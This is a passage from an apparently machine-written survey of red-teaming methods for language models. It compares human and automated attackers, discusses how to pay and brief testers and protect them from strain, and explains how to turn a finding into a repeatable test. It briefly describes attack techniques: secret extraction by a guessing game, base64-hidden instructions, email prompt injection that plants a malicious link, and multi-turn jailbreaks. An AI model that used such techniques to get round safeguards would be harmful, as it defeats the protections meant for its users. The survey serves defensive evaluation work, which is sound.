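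The paper also reports that successful manual solutions were typically 5.2 times faster than automated ones, although its median times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation give a ratio of 7.7. Either way, the comparison mostly reflects which challenges people chose to automate. The timer also ran from a user's first submission to the successful one, including nights and weekends. On one challenge, manual work was nearly seven times faster by median time (3.9 minutes versus 25.8 minutes) but more than 500 times slower by average time (321 hours versus 0.6 hours).

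The individual logs are more informative about what each method is good for. One automated session succeeded on its 614th variation of a database request, and few people would have kept going that long. A person working by hand got a chatbot to reveal its secret on the twelfth try by turning the request into a guessing game.

### People and programs on the same tasks

A fairer comparison gives people and programs the same targets. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 Crucible challenges to language models that could write and run their own code. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43. Only 4 of 69 people had solved one hard challenge, which three models each solved in one of their ten runs, within 20 minutes. But no model solved another challenge that 99 of 444 people had solved. Today's models are much stronger, so the list of unsolved challenges is probably out of date.

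Dawson and colleagues say that models can be more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. This comparison uses human times that reach an average of 1,297 hours, for the challenge that four people solved. That would be 54 days of nonstop work, so the timer evidently kept running during breaks here too.

*The Attacker Moves Second* studied the prize competition in which entrants together beat every defence, and also ran an automated search on 29 of the same scenarios. In the search, a language model proposed attacks and revised them based on the target's responses, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

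| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All human entrants together | 100% |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| The two others who tried all 29 | below 69% |

The best person broke about two more scenarios than the program. The whole group's lead was much larger, partly because hundreds of people could try each scenario while the program had one run. If each run had a 69% chance of breaking a scenario, three independent runs would break about 97% of scenarios, or fewer if some are much harder for the program than others. The researchers saw large differences between runs and expect that several runs would help a lot.

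An organiser choosing between one tester and one program could therefore reasonably choose the program. The case for the program is weaker against a large, motivated crowd, but most organisers don't have one.

### Do they find different failures?

A program that finds as many failures as people do may still find different ones. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave the first large-scale evidence of this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. At DeepMind, they had one language model write 500,000 questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. They compared the questions with 2,598 that paid testers had written for an earlier project.

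The testers tended to provoke the chatbot directly. About 36% of their questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% to 19% of the program's, depending on the method. The program often got offensive replies to ordinary small talk, such as questions about embarrassing moments. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the earlier project's data.

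That last figure doesn't prove that people would have missed those failures, because the testers had written far fewer questions and had been talking to other chatbots. Perez and colleagues also don't report how many failures people found that the program missed. The difference in style is better evidence that the two methods complement each other.

Programs can also keep repeating one idea. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke as many offensive replies as possible, its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The model had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, because that drew offensive replies. Milder training produced questions about as varied and effective as the ones people wrote.

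*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that programs with access to a model's internals can find highly effective, unnatural inputs that human testers often miss. However, the automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* tried many disguises and formats, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategy among them.

### Has automation caught up in long conversations?

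Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found that experienced testers holding whole conversations exposed weaknesses that automated single-message tests had missed. This comparison changed both the attacker and the number of messages allowed.

Programs can now hold conversations too, which seems to help them. *FERRET* (2026) describes one that succeeded in 27.4% of 1,000 examples labelled by people, but in 6% of single-turn examples. The program can also use images and other formats, so the extra turns may not explain the whole difference. But at least part of the human advantage in 2024 probably came from being allowed to continue the conversation.

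Whether programs now match people in conversation is less clear. *X-Teaming* (2025) compares another conversational attacker with earlier programs, and FERRET's single-turn comparison is also with a program. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* says that the most capable model attackers perform on par with experienced human testers, but it takes this claim from Kritz and colleagues. Programs can now attempt the kinds of attack that people do, and they may succeed as often. To find out, someone would have to give people and a current program the same targets, number of turns and judges.

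### A rule for dividing the work

The evidence supports trying a program on every kind of task first, then giving people the kinds where it does badly or where its results can't be checked automatically.

The results have to be kept separate for each kind of task. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, with equal numbers of truths and lies, the model alone would have succeeded about 47% of the time and people alone about 52%. Giving the lies to the model and the truths to people would have raised the success rate to about 71%. An organiser could have discovered this split with 20 trial sequences of each kind, in which the model would have succeeded about 18 times with lies and once with truths.

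The same rule would have worked in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where the program could have handled 20 scenarios and left nine for people, who broke them all. When a program fails to break a target, the organiser should send in people rather than assume the target is safe.

People should also contribute attack methods before the program starts. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested an automated attacker that chooses from a library of methods. The attacker succeeded 75% of the time with methods people had devised, 78% with methods a model had proposed, and 82% with both. These differences are small, but adding human methods takes little work.

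People are also useful as judges, especially when judging requires specialist knowledge. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relied on automatic judges but acknowledges that human evaluation would have been better and that deciding whether some outputs are really harmful takes expertise. Judges should check human attempts as strictly as the program's, because people changed the meaning more often in both rewriting experiments.

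The trial runs need repeating whenever a better attacking model comes out, because a program may now be able to do a task that only people could do months earlier. Testers' time is too expensive to keep spending on that task out of habit.

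## How do instructions, pay and strain affect testers?

Testers' results depend heavily on what the organiser asks them to do and what they are rewarded for. Few researchers have run experiments on how to brief or pay people who test language models, so the best evidence on pay comes from software security. The evidence on how to protect testers from strain is even weaker.

### Four ways to pay

Take the two imaginary testers from the discussion of coverage, who each made 100 attempts. With made-up rates, they would earn the following.

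| Reward rule | 40 successes, one category | 10 successes, eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per attempt | $100 | $100 |
| $4 per success | $160 | $40 |
| $40 per new category | $40 | $320 |

Paying by severity could favour either tester, depending on how bad their finds were.

Paying per attempt encourages quick, repetitive work, such as the template attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers submitted in 2022. But it also lets testers try an unlikely idea without losing money if it fails.

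Paying per success gives testers a reason to repeat whatever works and to submit borderline cases, though Redwood's contractors produced borderline cases even without such a rule. It also means testers earn less when the model is harder to beat. In the 2021 trial of four reading-comprehension models, workers earned about $11 an hour, including bonuses, against the easiest version and $8 against the hardest.

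The problem is much bigger without base pay. At the 0.4% success rate against Guo and colleagues' hardened model, someone who made 250 independent attempts would have a 37% chance of earning nothing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for raising a risk score, but pays members of the public in its bounty programme only when they succeed.

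Rewarding testers for each new kind of failure they find should improve coverage, but none of these studies tests this. It would probably also give testers a reason to report one weakness as several, and to keep a half-finished idea secret in case a colleague claimed it first. Someone would also have to decide what counts as new.

Rewards based on severity have the best evidence. Google pays outsiders who report security flaws in its products. In July 2024 it raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after. Flaws that reviewers rated high or critical rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, and reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7. Two other Google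 programmes, whose rewards stayed the same, had no significant increase.

Pay probably caused some of this rise, though the evidence isn't conclusive. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found one for the most sensitive systems (p = 0.028) but not for high-severity flaws in general (p = 0.42). Existing participants shifted towards more valuable flaws. The number of newcomers didn't grow, but a few of them were very productive. Some may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained.

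The average payment for a high-severity flaw rose from about $2,300 to $7,600, and Google paid the higher rate even for flaws that people would have reported anyway. As a result, each extra flaw cost about $17,000, calculated as the increase in monthly spending divided by the number of extra flaws.

A large top prize won't motivate everyone. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), three interviewees chose programmes mainly by their payments for low- and medium-severity flaws, because they doubted they would find anything critical. Severity is also harder to judge for chat models. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. They note that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to rate, while judgments about harmful content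 are subjective and need a detailed policy.

A sensible compromise would be to pay testers fairly for their time and add a bonus for each validated failure of a new kind, with a larger bonus for severe ones. This is an inference from the evidence above, and nobody has tested the combination on red-teamers. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of people working with AI, recommends asking which behaviour a bonus encourages and piloting the bonus first.

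### When the boss wants the defence to win

A manager's wishes can matter more to employees than a bonus. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or closely related work. One said his boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another's team used a forecasting system to fabricate weather disasters and found a way into the software behind it. Managers at first thought the fake disasters might make good publicity, then angrily ordered the team to stop.

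Timing adds to this pressure, because organisations often brought in red-teamers only after building the product, when a serious finding could delay the launch. In one project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. We can't tell from seventeen interviews how common such pressure is. An organiser can reduce it by having testers report to someone who doesn't own the launch date.

### What to tell testers about the target

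In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) say that a brief for outside testers might describe the model and its known limitations, its existing safeguards, how to use the interface, which risks have priority and how to record results.

Testers waste less effort when they know what the target model can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions disguised in base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model may be able to read and obey these instructions, but a small one may not understand them, so there is little point in trying them on it.

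It is less clear whether testers benefit from knowing how the defences work. One of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed thought that testers who know how developers trained a model look for weaknesses in that training and become less creative. But AISI's team evidently found inside information useful. An organiser with enough testers could tell all of them what the system does and who uses it, explain the defences to only half, and compare what the two halves find to see whether the information helped.

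Ahmad and colleagues point out that testing an early version of the model without safeguards shows what it is capable of, but the results may be obsolete by launch. Testing the released product covers all its protections, but by then the public is already using it.

### How specific to make the goal

A very narrow goal is easy to score, but testers can easily meet it without learning much. Ren and colleagues interviewed an expert who had written prompts to see whether a government chatbot would produce any term from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. This kind of test misses every harmful answer that contains none of those terms.

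Ahmad and colleagues recommend open-ended instructions for discovering new risks and more structured ones for testing known risks. Testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, a risk few people would have predicted.

Microsoft's team takes a useful middle course. It starts with a possible real-world harm, then works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. In its plans, it lists the system, the person to imitate, the methods, the weakness and the impact. For an assistant that summarises email, the person might be a scammer who hides an instruction in a message, and the impact might be a malicious link in the summary.

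Testers can also be asked to imitate ordinary users instead of attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident. To test an image generator for gender bias, they wrote everyday prompts that didn't mention gender, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss. They ran each prompt 50 times and recorded the genders of the people in the pictures. Testers told only to devise clever attacks would probably have missed this kind of bias.

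Examples may help more than definitions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* simulated red-teaming with AI attackers, whose attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time with definitions of harm and 18.7% without. But the instructions came from five templates, and no template was tested both with and without examples, so other differences between the templates could explain the gap. A formal definition of harm may also have made the AI attackers more reluctant to attack. People probably wouldn't react that way, and they need to know what the judges will accept, so an organiser should give them both examples and definitions.

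### Session length and sharing

The same study reviewed 228 exercises and methods, in which testing lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. None of the sources compares session lengths experimentally, so organisers have to choose a length to suit the system being tested. In 2025, AISI's experts needed seven hours to break one system's defences. A crowdworker's 45-minute session on a system that strong would mostly show that it resists attacks of that length.

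Longer sessions eventually bring diminishing returns. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) models this for people who look for software flaws. If Pₖ is the chance that someone who has already found k flaws will find another, then

**Pₖ₊₁ = β × Pₖ**

where β is less than 1. The model sets the chance of a first find at 100%. If β is 0.7, the chances of the next three are 70%, 49% and 34%. A newcomer with different skills starts again from the top, which favours bringing in new people over keeping the same ones for longer. The formula leaves out learning, though, so organisers shouldn't replace testers before they have got used to the target.

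When testers share what they find, a good method can spread quickly. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite each piece of misinformation in many ways. His colleagues adopted the idea, and he says that their team then began to lead its exercises against the defenders. But sharing can also make everyone try the same thing, as the network break-ins suggested. A reasonable plan, also untested, is for people to work alone first, then share what worked and what didn't before a second session. If the organiser pays a bonus for new kinds of failure, part of it should go to the whole team under this plan, or testers will have little reason to share.

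### The strain of the work

The work can be upsetting, which gives testers another reason to talk to each other. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming carries risks beyond those of content moderation, the job of reviewing disturbing material that users post. Besides seeing abusive material, as moderators do, red-teamers may have to think and write like an abuser to get the model to produce it.

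The evidence on repeated exposure to harmful content comes mostly from moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared moderators with people in technical support and data labelling. It concludes that moderation potentially puts some workers at greater risk of mental health problems, but does not claim that the job causes them. The researchers think red-teamers could face similar risks.

In discussing role-play, Pendse and colleagues rely partly on studies of slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who have killed, whose experiences are far more extreme than role-playing in text. A closer comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. The experiment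 shows that pretending to hurt someone can be stressful at the time, but it doesn't show that it does lasting harm.

Pendse and colleagues also cite interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. If that is common, paying per success rewards people for doing what upsets them most. However, Anthropic's crowdworkers generally felt positive about their tasks in 2022. The Korean study of stereotyping, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, found a rise in distress but measured it only immediately before and after the task. It also describes psychological research on red-teamers as limited.

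Researchers have paid even less attention to fatigue. One interviewee told Ren and colleagues that repetitive labelling of harmful material was mentally exhausting. Tired testers may also miss failures or run out of ideas. Pendse and colleagues cite research linking uncontrollable stress to lower creativity, and suggest testing whether better support helps red-teamers find more weaknesses.

Some workers face more of the strain than others. One woman told Ren and colleagues that her company gradually moved all testing for AI-generated pornography to women after men complained about how it affected them. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of how to warn crowdworkers about disturbing tasks, notes that crowdworkers are less likely than employed moderators to have mental health support at work. Automation may make the remaining work harsher. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that people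 increasingly get the complex and sensitive material as machines take over routine labelling.

### Which protections have evidence?

None of these sources reports a trial of any protection on red-teamers. Most of the ideas come from other jobs.

| Protection | Where the idea comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to colleagues | Content moderators | Linked to lower distress in a study of moderators |
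| Counselling | Content moderators | Availability linked to lower distress, but use not significantly linked |
| Smaller images, no sound | Content moderators | Moderators' own accounts |
| Daily limits on exposure | Meme labelling | In use, effect unknown |
| Leaving a role behind after a session | Actors | Recommended only |
| Varied assignments | Social workers | Recommended only |
| Warnings, consent and freedom to stop | AI companies | Recommended, effect unknown |

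The results on counselling could hide a real benefit, because people in more distress are more likely to see a counsellor. People who are coping well may also find it easier to chat to colleagues, so the chatting may not be what helps them. Some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared upsetting the counsellor or thought their employer would hear about it. Pendse and colleagues therefore suggest confidential support that is clearly separate from the employer, and paid peer supporters who have done the job themselves.

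Actors use a technique called de-roling, in which they deliberately mark the end of a performance. For remote testers, Pendse and colleagues suggest using a separate computer profile or chat application for attacks, then talking about how the session felt. Testers whose confidentiality agreements bar them from discussing a jailbreak with outsiders may still be free to discuss their feelings about it.

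It is easy to limit how much harmful material testers see, but hard to know what the limit should be. *STEMTOX* (2025), which presents a system for detecting toxic memes, limited its labellers to 50 items a day and held a daily 15-minute wellbeing session. There is no evidence that 50 is safer than 100, or that the same limit suits someone holding long abusive conversations.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teams need processes that let people disengage when they need to. This only works if testers don't lose pay for stopping, which is another argument for a decent base rate of pay. Organisers needn't wait for trials before offering cheap protections like this. They could introduce more expensive protections to randomly chosen teams first, and measure testers' distress both on the day and weeks later.

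### Can red-teaming support a public assurance?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues argue that companies and governments overstate what red-teaming can do. They conclude that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, most of them by companies, and 104 research papers. The exercises differed in goals, testers, resources and reporting. Only half led to published examples of harmful output, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

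They don't think red-teaming is useless. In all six cases, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their objection is that "we red-teamed it" tells the public very little, and they propose questions that an organiser should answer:

- **Before:** Which version of the model are people testing, and with what safeguards? Which weakness are they looking for, and why that one? How much risk is acceptable, and what counts as success? Who is on the team, what might they overlook, and what are their incentives?
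- **During:** How much time and computing power do testers have, and does this match a real attacker's resources? What instructions, access and tools do they get?
- **After:** What did the exercise cost, and did it meet its criteria? Who will see the results, and why is anything withheld? Who will fix the problems, how will they check the fixes, and who is accountable?

Practitioners accept much of this. Ahmad and colleagues, citing Feffer and colleagues, concede that red-teaming is "not a panacea". They also give examples of testing that changed a product. In one, testers of the image generator DALL-E found they could get sexual images by describing things that looked similar instead, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before release.

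Bullwinkel and colleagues reply to the sceptics more directly. They argue that red-teaming is meant to find new kinds of harm and problems specific to one product, not to produce comparable scores, which is the job of benchmarks. They also think nobody can guarantee a system's safety, so the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They suggest that Microsoft's way of describing attacks could be a step towards common standards, but warn that rigid frameworks are often too restrictive.

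This is a good defence of red-teaming as a way to find problems, but a weaker answer to the complaint about public assurances, because both companies chose which successes to describe and readers can't tell what their testers missed. If the aim is to make attacks harder, though, a company can publish how hard they are, including how many hours testers needed, how skilled they were and what access they had. AISI's timings come close to this. Outsiders would also need to know what the testers were told to look for. Where the exact instructions are too sensitive to publish, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* recommends describing their main features, such as how specific they were and whether they defined harm.

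## How does a tester's find become a reusable test?

A developer who fixes a weakness needs to check that the fix worked and that the weakness doesn't return in the next version of the model. A tester's find isn't enough for this because it is one output from one prompt, and usually only the tester has judged that output to be bad.

A tester's find often never becomes a reusable test. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five people who build applications on language models and found that their tests were often just a list of examples in a shared document. On one team, three developers sent about 100 queries in an hour or two and kept the current instructions if the answers looked good. Lee and Kahng argue that red-teaming has a similar problem, because its findings are rarely added to a permanent set of tests.

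A harmless find from the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference can illustrate the whole process. A researcher from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, was testing an open model called OLMo. The researcher claimed to be a lawyer with a case about food trucks and asked for a summary of Nevada's AI Sanitation Bill. No such bill exists, but OLMo gave it a number, H.B. 535, and described its purpose.

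### Recording the find

The record should contain the whole conversation, the model version and its settings, any hidden instructions, and any filters around the model, which are easy to forget. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which a second model, WildGuard, screened OLMo's conversations for harmful content. While processing reports, the organisers discovered that harmful requests were being sent back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than being blocked. Many of the reported flaws partly reflected this arrangement. A developer who reran the same prompts with a stricter filter might wrongly conclude that OLMo had improved.

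The tester should also record the attempts that didn't work. The contest's software logged every prompt and output, so entrants couldn't make a rare failure look common by submitting only the bad outputs. Spot checks still found several reports whose claims didn't match their own data.

It also helps if testers say in plain words what they think is wrong. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. Entrants had to rewrite each successful prompt to describe what the picture really showed, so "sleeping horse in ketchup" might become "dead horse in blood". Someone who later judges many similar pictures then knows what to look for.

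### Repeating it

The DEF CON contest drew 495 people, who submitted 200 reports. The judges sent most of the reports back at the first review, usually because the report gave one example of a well-known kind of failure. A single bad output may also be a fluke.

On the first day the organisers introduced rewards of $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. By the end of the day they had stopped paying for individual jailbreaks because entrants could mass-produce them. According to CSET, the $500 reward required hundreds of samples, enough to show a statistically significant tendency to misbehave.

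It takes hundreds of replies to show that the model broke a promise, because its documentation stated the promises as percentages. One was that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, so a few failures would not break it. Suppose a tester suspects that OLMo refuses only 90% of such questions about left-handed people. Two bad replies out of 20 would prove little, because a model that fails exactly 5% of the time would do at least as badly in about a quarter of sets of 20. The chance of such a model giving 30 or more bad replies out of 300 is less than one in a thousand.

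The same reasoning gives the uncertainty in any failure rate. If k of n repeated runs fail, the estimated rate is p = k ÷ n, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is

**p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)**

If the request about the Nevada bill failed 30% of the time (a made-up rate), the intervals would be as follows.

| Runs | Failures | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 10% to 50% |
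| 100 | 30 | 21% to 39% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 34% |

Four times as many runs are needed to halve the uncertainty. (The formula is unreliable when there are very few failures or very few passes.)

The original output should not count toward a prompt's measured failure rate, because the tester picked it out for being bad. If a tester tries 100 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 10% chance of failing, about ten will fail. Each of those will appear to have a 100% failure rate, but on fresh runs each will fail about 10% of the time.

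Repeating one prompt also doesn't show how often the model fails on others. The CSET researcher first submitted eight prompts, with detailed statistics for each, and the judges asked for 20 different ones. Using more prompts makes the average failure rate more precise. If failure rates differ between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average over eight prompts has a margin of error of about 21 points, however many times the tester runs each one, while the average over 20 has a margin of about 13 points.

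### Getting other people to confirm it

In the Adversarial Nibbler contest, five professional raters checked each of about 1,500 submitted pictures. They often agreed with entrants about sex and violence, but hardly ever about stereotypes.

| Type of harm | Pictures that entrants gave this label | At least one of five raters did | At least three did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
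| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |

Keeping only the reports that most raters confirmed would therefore have left almost no tests for stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds and experiences strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and think the raters were less diverse than the entrants. Reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 crowd study also disagreed a lot about what counted as harmful. When entrants and raters disagree this much, the organiser should probably ask people from the group depicted before discarding the reports.

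Confirmation also takes a lot of time. A rater spent just over five minutes on each picture, so rating the whole collection five times would have taken more than 600 hours.

The Nevada find is much easier to check in at least one respect, because anyone can look up whether a bill exists. The CSET researcher had started by trying to get OLMo to agree with common misconceptions about the law. That worked too, but somebody had to read each answer closely to see whether the model had endorsed the mistake. With an invented bill, any confident summary is wrong. When two tests expose the same weakness, a tester should usually pick the one that is easier to judge.

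It was less clear which rule the model had broken. The documentation given to entrants could be read as allowing legal advice, but other documentation they hadn't seen ruled it out. The question mattered because, as McGregor and colleagues mention, there had been two incidents in which lawyers submitted court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. The organisers added a warning to the documentation, and the CSET researcher won the prize for the best single submission.

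Judges also need to be able to read the outputs. On the second day, the organisers required submissions in English because they had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. This made their decisions more reliable, but nobody could then earn a reward for weaknesses that appear only in other languages.

### Finding the cause

A test built around food trucks in Nevada would be of little use if the weakness has nothing to do with either. The tester can find out by changing one thing at a time and running each version repeatedly:

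- If the failure disappears when the user no longer claims to be a lawyer, the model may be deferring to apparent expertise.
- If the model also gets a real Nevada law wrong, it may simply know little about state law.
- If it also summarises an invented novel, the weakness isn't specifically legal.
- If it says that the bill doesn't exist when asked directly, but summarises it anyway when asked for a summary, the form of the request is probably to blame.

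The CSET researcher already expected the third result. The researcher knew that language models readily make things up and looked for a use in which made-up answers could hurt someone. So the find probably combined this general weakness with a missing safeguard on legal advice. A developer could add that safeguard and leave the model just as likely to invent a medical guideline.

Lee and Kahng built a tool that guides people through this step. When a user marks an answer as wrong, the tool prompts the user for a short reason and suggests two. It then writes three similar inputs so the user can see whether the reason predicts more failures. In their example, a bank's chatbot refuses to discuss credit scores because the customer also mentions looking for a job. The user's reason is that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores whatever else the customer mentions, and the tool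 tries the same question in other circumstances.

In a study with 16 people, participants built larger test sets and wrote more detailed instructions for the model with the tool than with a simpler version. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that they had identified the right causes.

Three similar inputs are also too few if failures are random and each input is run only once. If the tester's explanation is correct and each input fails 30% of the time, there is a 34% chance that none of the three will fail, which would lead the tester to abandon the explanation. Running each input ten times would nearly always prevent this.

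### Turning the prompt into a scenario

Once the tester has a likely cause, the prompt can become a scenario with variable parts, much like the museum refund request.

| Part | Original find | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| User | Lawyer | Tenant, café owner, student |
| Document | State bill | Court ruling, city by-law, tax form |
| Request | Summary | Deadline, penalty, exact quotation |
| What depends on it | A court case | Paying a fine, signing a lease, homework |
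| Conversation | One message | Questions about real laws first, or a user who insists that the document exists |

The scenario also needs a rule for judging the reply. The model fails if it describes the contents of a non-existent document as fact, and passes if it says it can't find the document or asks where the user heard of it. Some versions should use real documents, because otherwise a model that denied the existence of every document would get a perfect score.

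Published collections of tests often leave out several of these parts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people, of whom twelve had created red-teaming datasets and ten had reused existing ones. They concluded that how the interviewees thought about risk led them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. Nineteen of the 22 worked only on single messages.

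All 22 had backgrounds in computer science and 15 were PhD students, while only three of the people who accepted an invitation worked in industry. Testing teams at large companies may work differently, but companies also use public datasets, and anyone who reuses a dataset inherits its gaps. The invented law would be a nuisance to a curious student and a much bigger problem for a tenant deciding whether to withhold rent, but a dataset that contains only the question doesn't show which of them is asking.

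### Expanding a scenario into conversations

Programs can now turn a written scenario into a whole conversation. One of the best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic says people can use it to test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that a non-profit took over Petri's development in May, and that Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

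In Petri, a person writes a seed, a short description of the situation to test. An auditor model holds a conversation with the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools the target needs, such as a legal database. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds.

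For the Nevada find, a seed might tell the auditor to play a café owner who has heard from a neighbour about a new hygiene law. The auditor could begin with ordinary questions about opening a café and mention the invented law in its fourth message. If the target expresses doubt, the auditor could say that the neighbour has already paid a fine. Writing dozens of such conversations by hand would take days.

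An auditor that writes its messages as it goes is convenient, but it never gives two target models quite the same test. One model may fail more often only because the auditor pushed it harder. The auditor may also depart from the seed, for example by asking about a real law or revealing that the document is fictional. A fixed script avoids both problems, but its later messages may make no sense as replies to what a new model says. It would be sensible to compare models on a fixed set of opening messages and use live conversations to look for new failures.

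People are still needed before and after the automated step. In its 2026 work on AI agents that misbehave in simulated workplaces, Anthropic describes thinking up situations where a failure would plausibly do harm, writing them as simulated deployments, and running them through Petri before a manual stage.

### Checking the variants

If a program fills in the scenario's parts to produce 500 versions, some will be faulty. With hundreds of plausible invented law titles, a few will probably match real laws, and a model that summarises one of those correctly will be marked as failing. Other versions will contradict themselves, for example by describing a student who needs the document for a client.

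An organiser could limit the checking by reviewing a sample of the tests that a program makes from each template, and discarding all of a template's tests if too many in the sample are bad. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), a large experiment on question writing, applied this rule to writers. People checked about 20% of the questions, and if at least a fifth of one writer's checked questions were bad, the researchers discarded everything by that writer.

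The rule takes little work to apply, but it is crude. About a quarter of the time, a writer with a true error rate of 10% would have at least two bad questions in a sample of ten and so lose all their work. Some faulty questions also got through, including a few about the structure of the passage, even though the instructions ruled such questions out.

Testers save effort by asking a program for difficult variants instead of typical ones. Lee and Kahng tested this with simulated users who each followed a fixed policy on what an online forum or review site should allow. About 64% of their tool's suggestions were real failures under the user's policy, compared with 50% when they just asked a model for adversarial inputs and 3% when they asked for typical ones. Most of the tool's gain over typical inputs therefore came from asking for difficult ones.

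They also report that 92% of the tool's suggestions were failures under at least one of four policies, compared with 68% of the simple adversarial suggestions. They take this as a sign that the tool finds grey areas where reasonable policies differ. But the 92% also counts any suggestion that fails under all four policies, so it doesn't measure how many are in a grey area.

### Removing duplicates

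The 500 versions would still test only one weakness. The CSET researcher's last twelve prompts also tested a single weakness, and several of them replaced one invented legal document with another. Such prompts help estimate how often a weakness appears, but an organiser who counted each one as a separate discovery would greatly overestimate coverage.

Enthusiastic testers who repeat themselves can distort a collection. One entrant in the Adversarial Nibbler contest tried about 7,000 prompts and supplied 37% of the submitted pictures. To limit the distortion, Quaye and colleagues analysed a random 147 of that person's 566 submissions and repeated the analysis ten times with different samples. The contest's scoring also rewarded variety. Entrants earned points for each rater who found the prompt safe but the picture harmful, and the contest multiplied their total by a measure of how varied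 their prompts were.

Public datasets overlap too. When Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched a popular website for red-teaming data, many of the lower-ranked results were copies of those higher up. Several of their interviewees said prompts within a dataset may differ by only a few words. Automatic paraphrases of human examples, like those Redwood Research used for training, add to this overlap.

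A program can easily find prompts with similar wording, but two prompts can expose the same weakness in very different words. An invented bill and an invented medicine leaflet, for example, have little vocabulary in common. A more reliable check is whether one change to the model stops both failures. If it does, they probably had the same cause and should share a group. The developer can then report results by group, so that a weakness with 300 variants doesn't count 300 times as much as a weakness with one.

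### Judging the outputs

With 500 versions and ten runs each, every new model produces 5,000 replies. People can't read them all, so a judge model has to do most of the work. In Adversarial Nibbler, automatic classifiers labelled as safe about 14% of the pictures that people had found harmful. They also flagged about 13% of the pictures that people had found safe. (The researchers counted a picture as harmful unless at least three of the five raters called it safe.)

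These classifiers judged pictures from image generators, so the percentages may not apply to judges of text. But errors of this size would badly distort a comparison between models. By the earlier formula for a judge's errors, a model that truly fails 30% of the time would appear to fail about 35% of the time. If the developer cut the true rate to 2%, the measured rate would still be about 14%, nearly all of it false alarms, so a fifteenfold improvement would look less than threefold.

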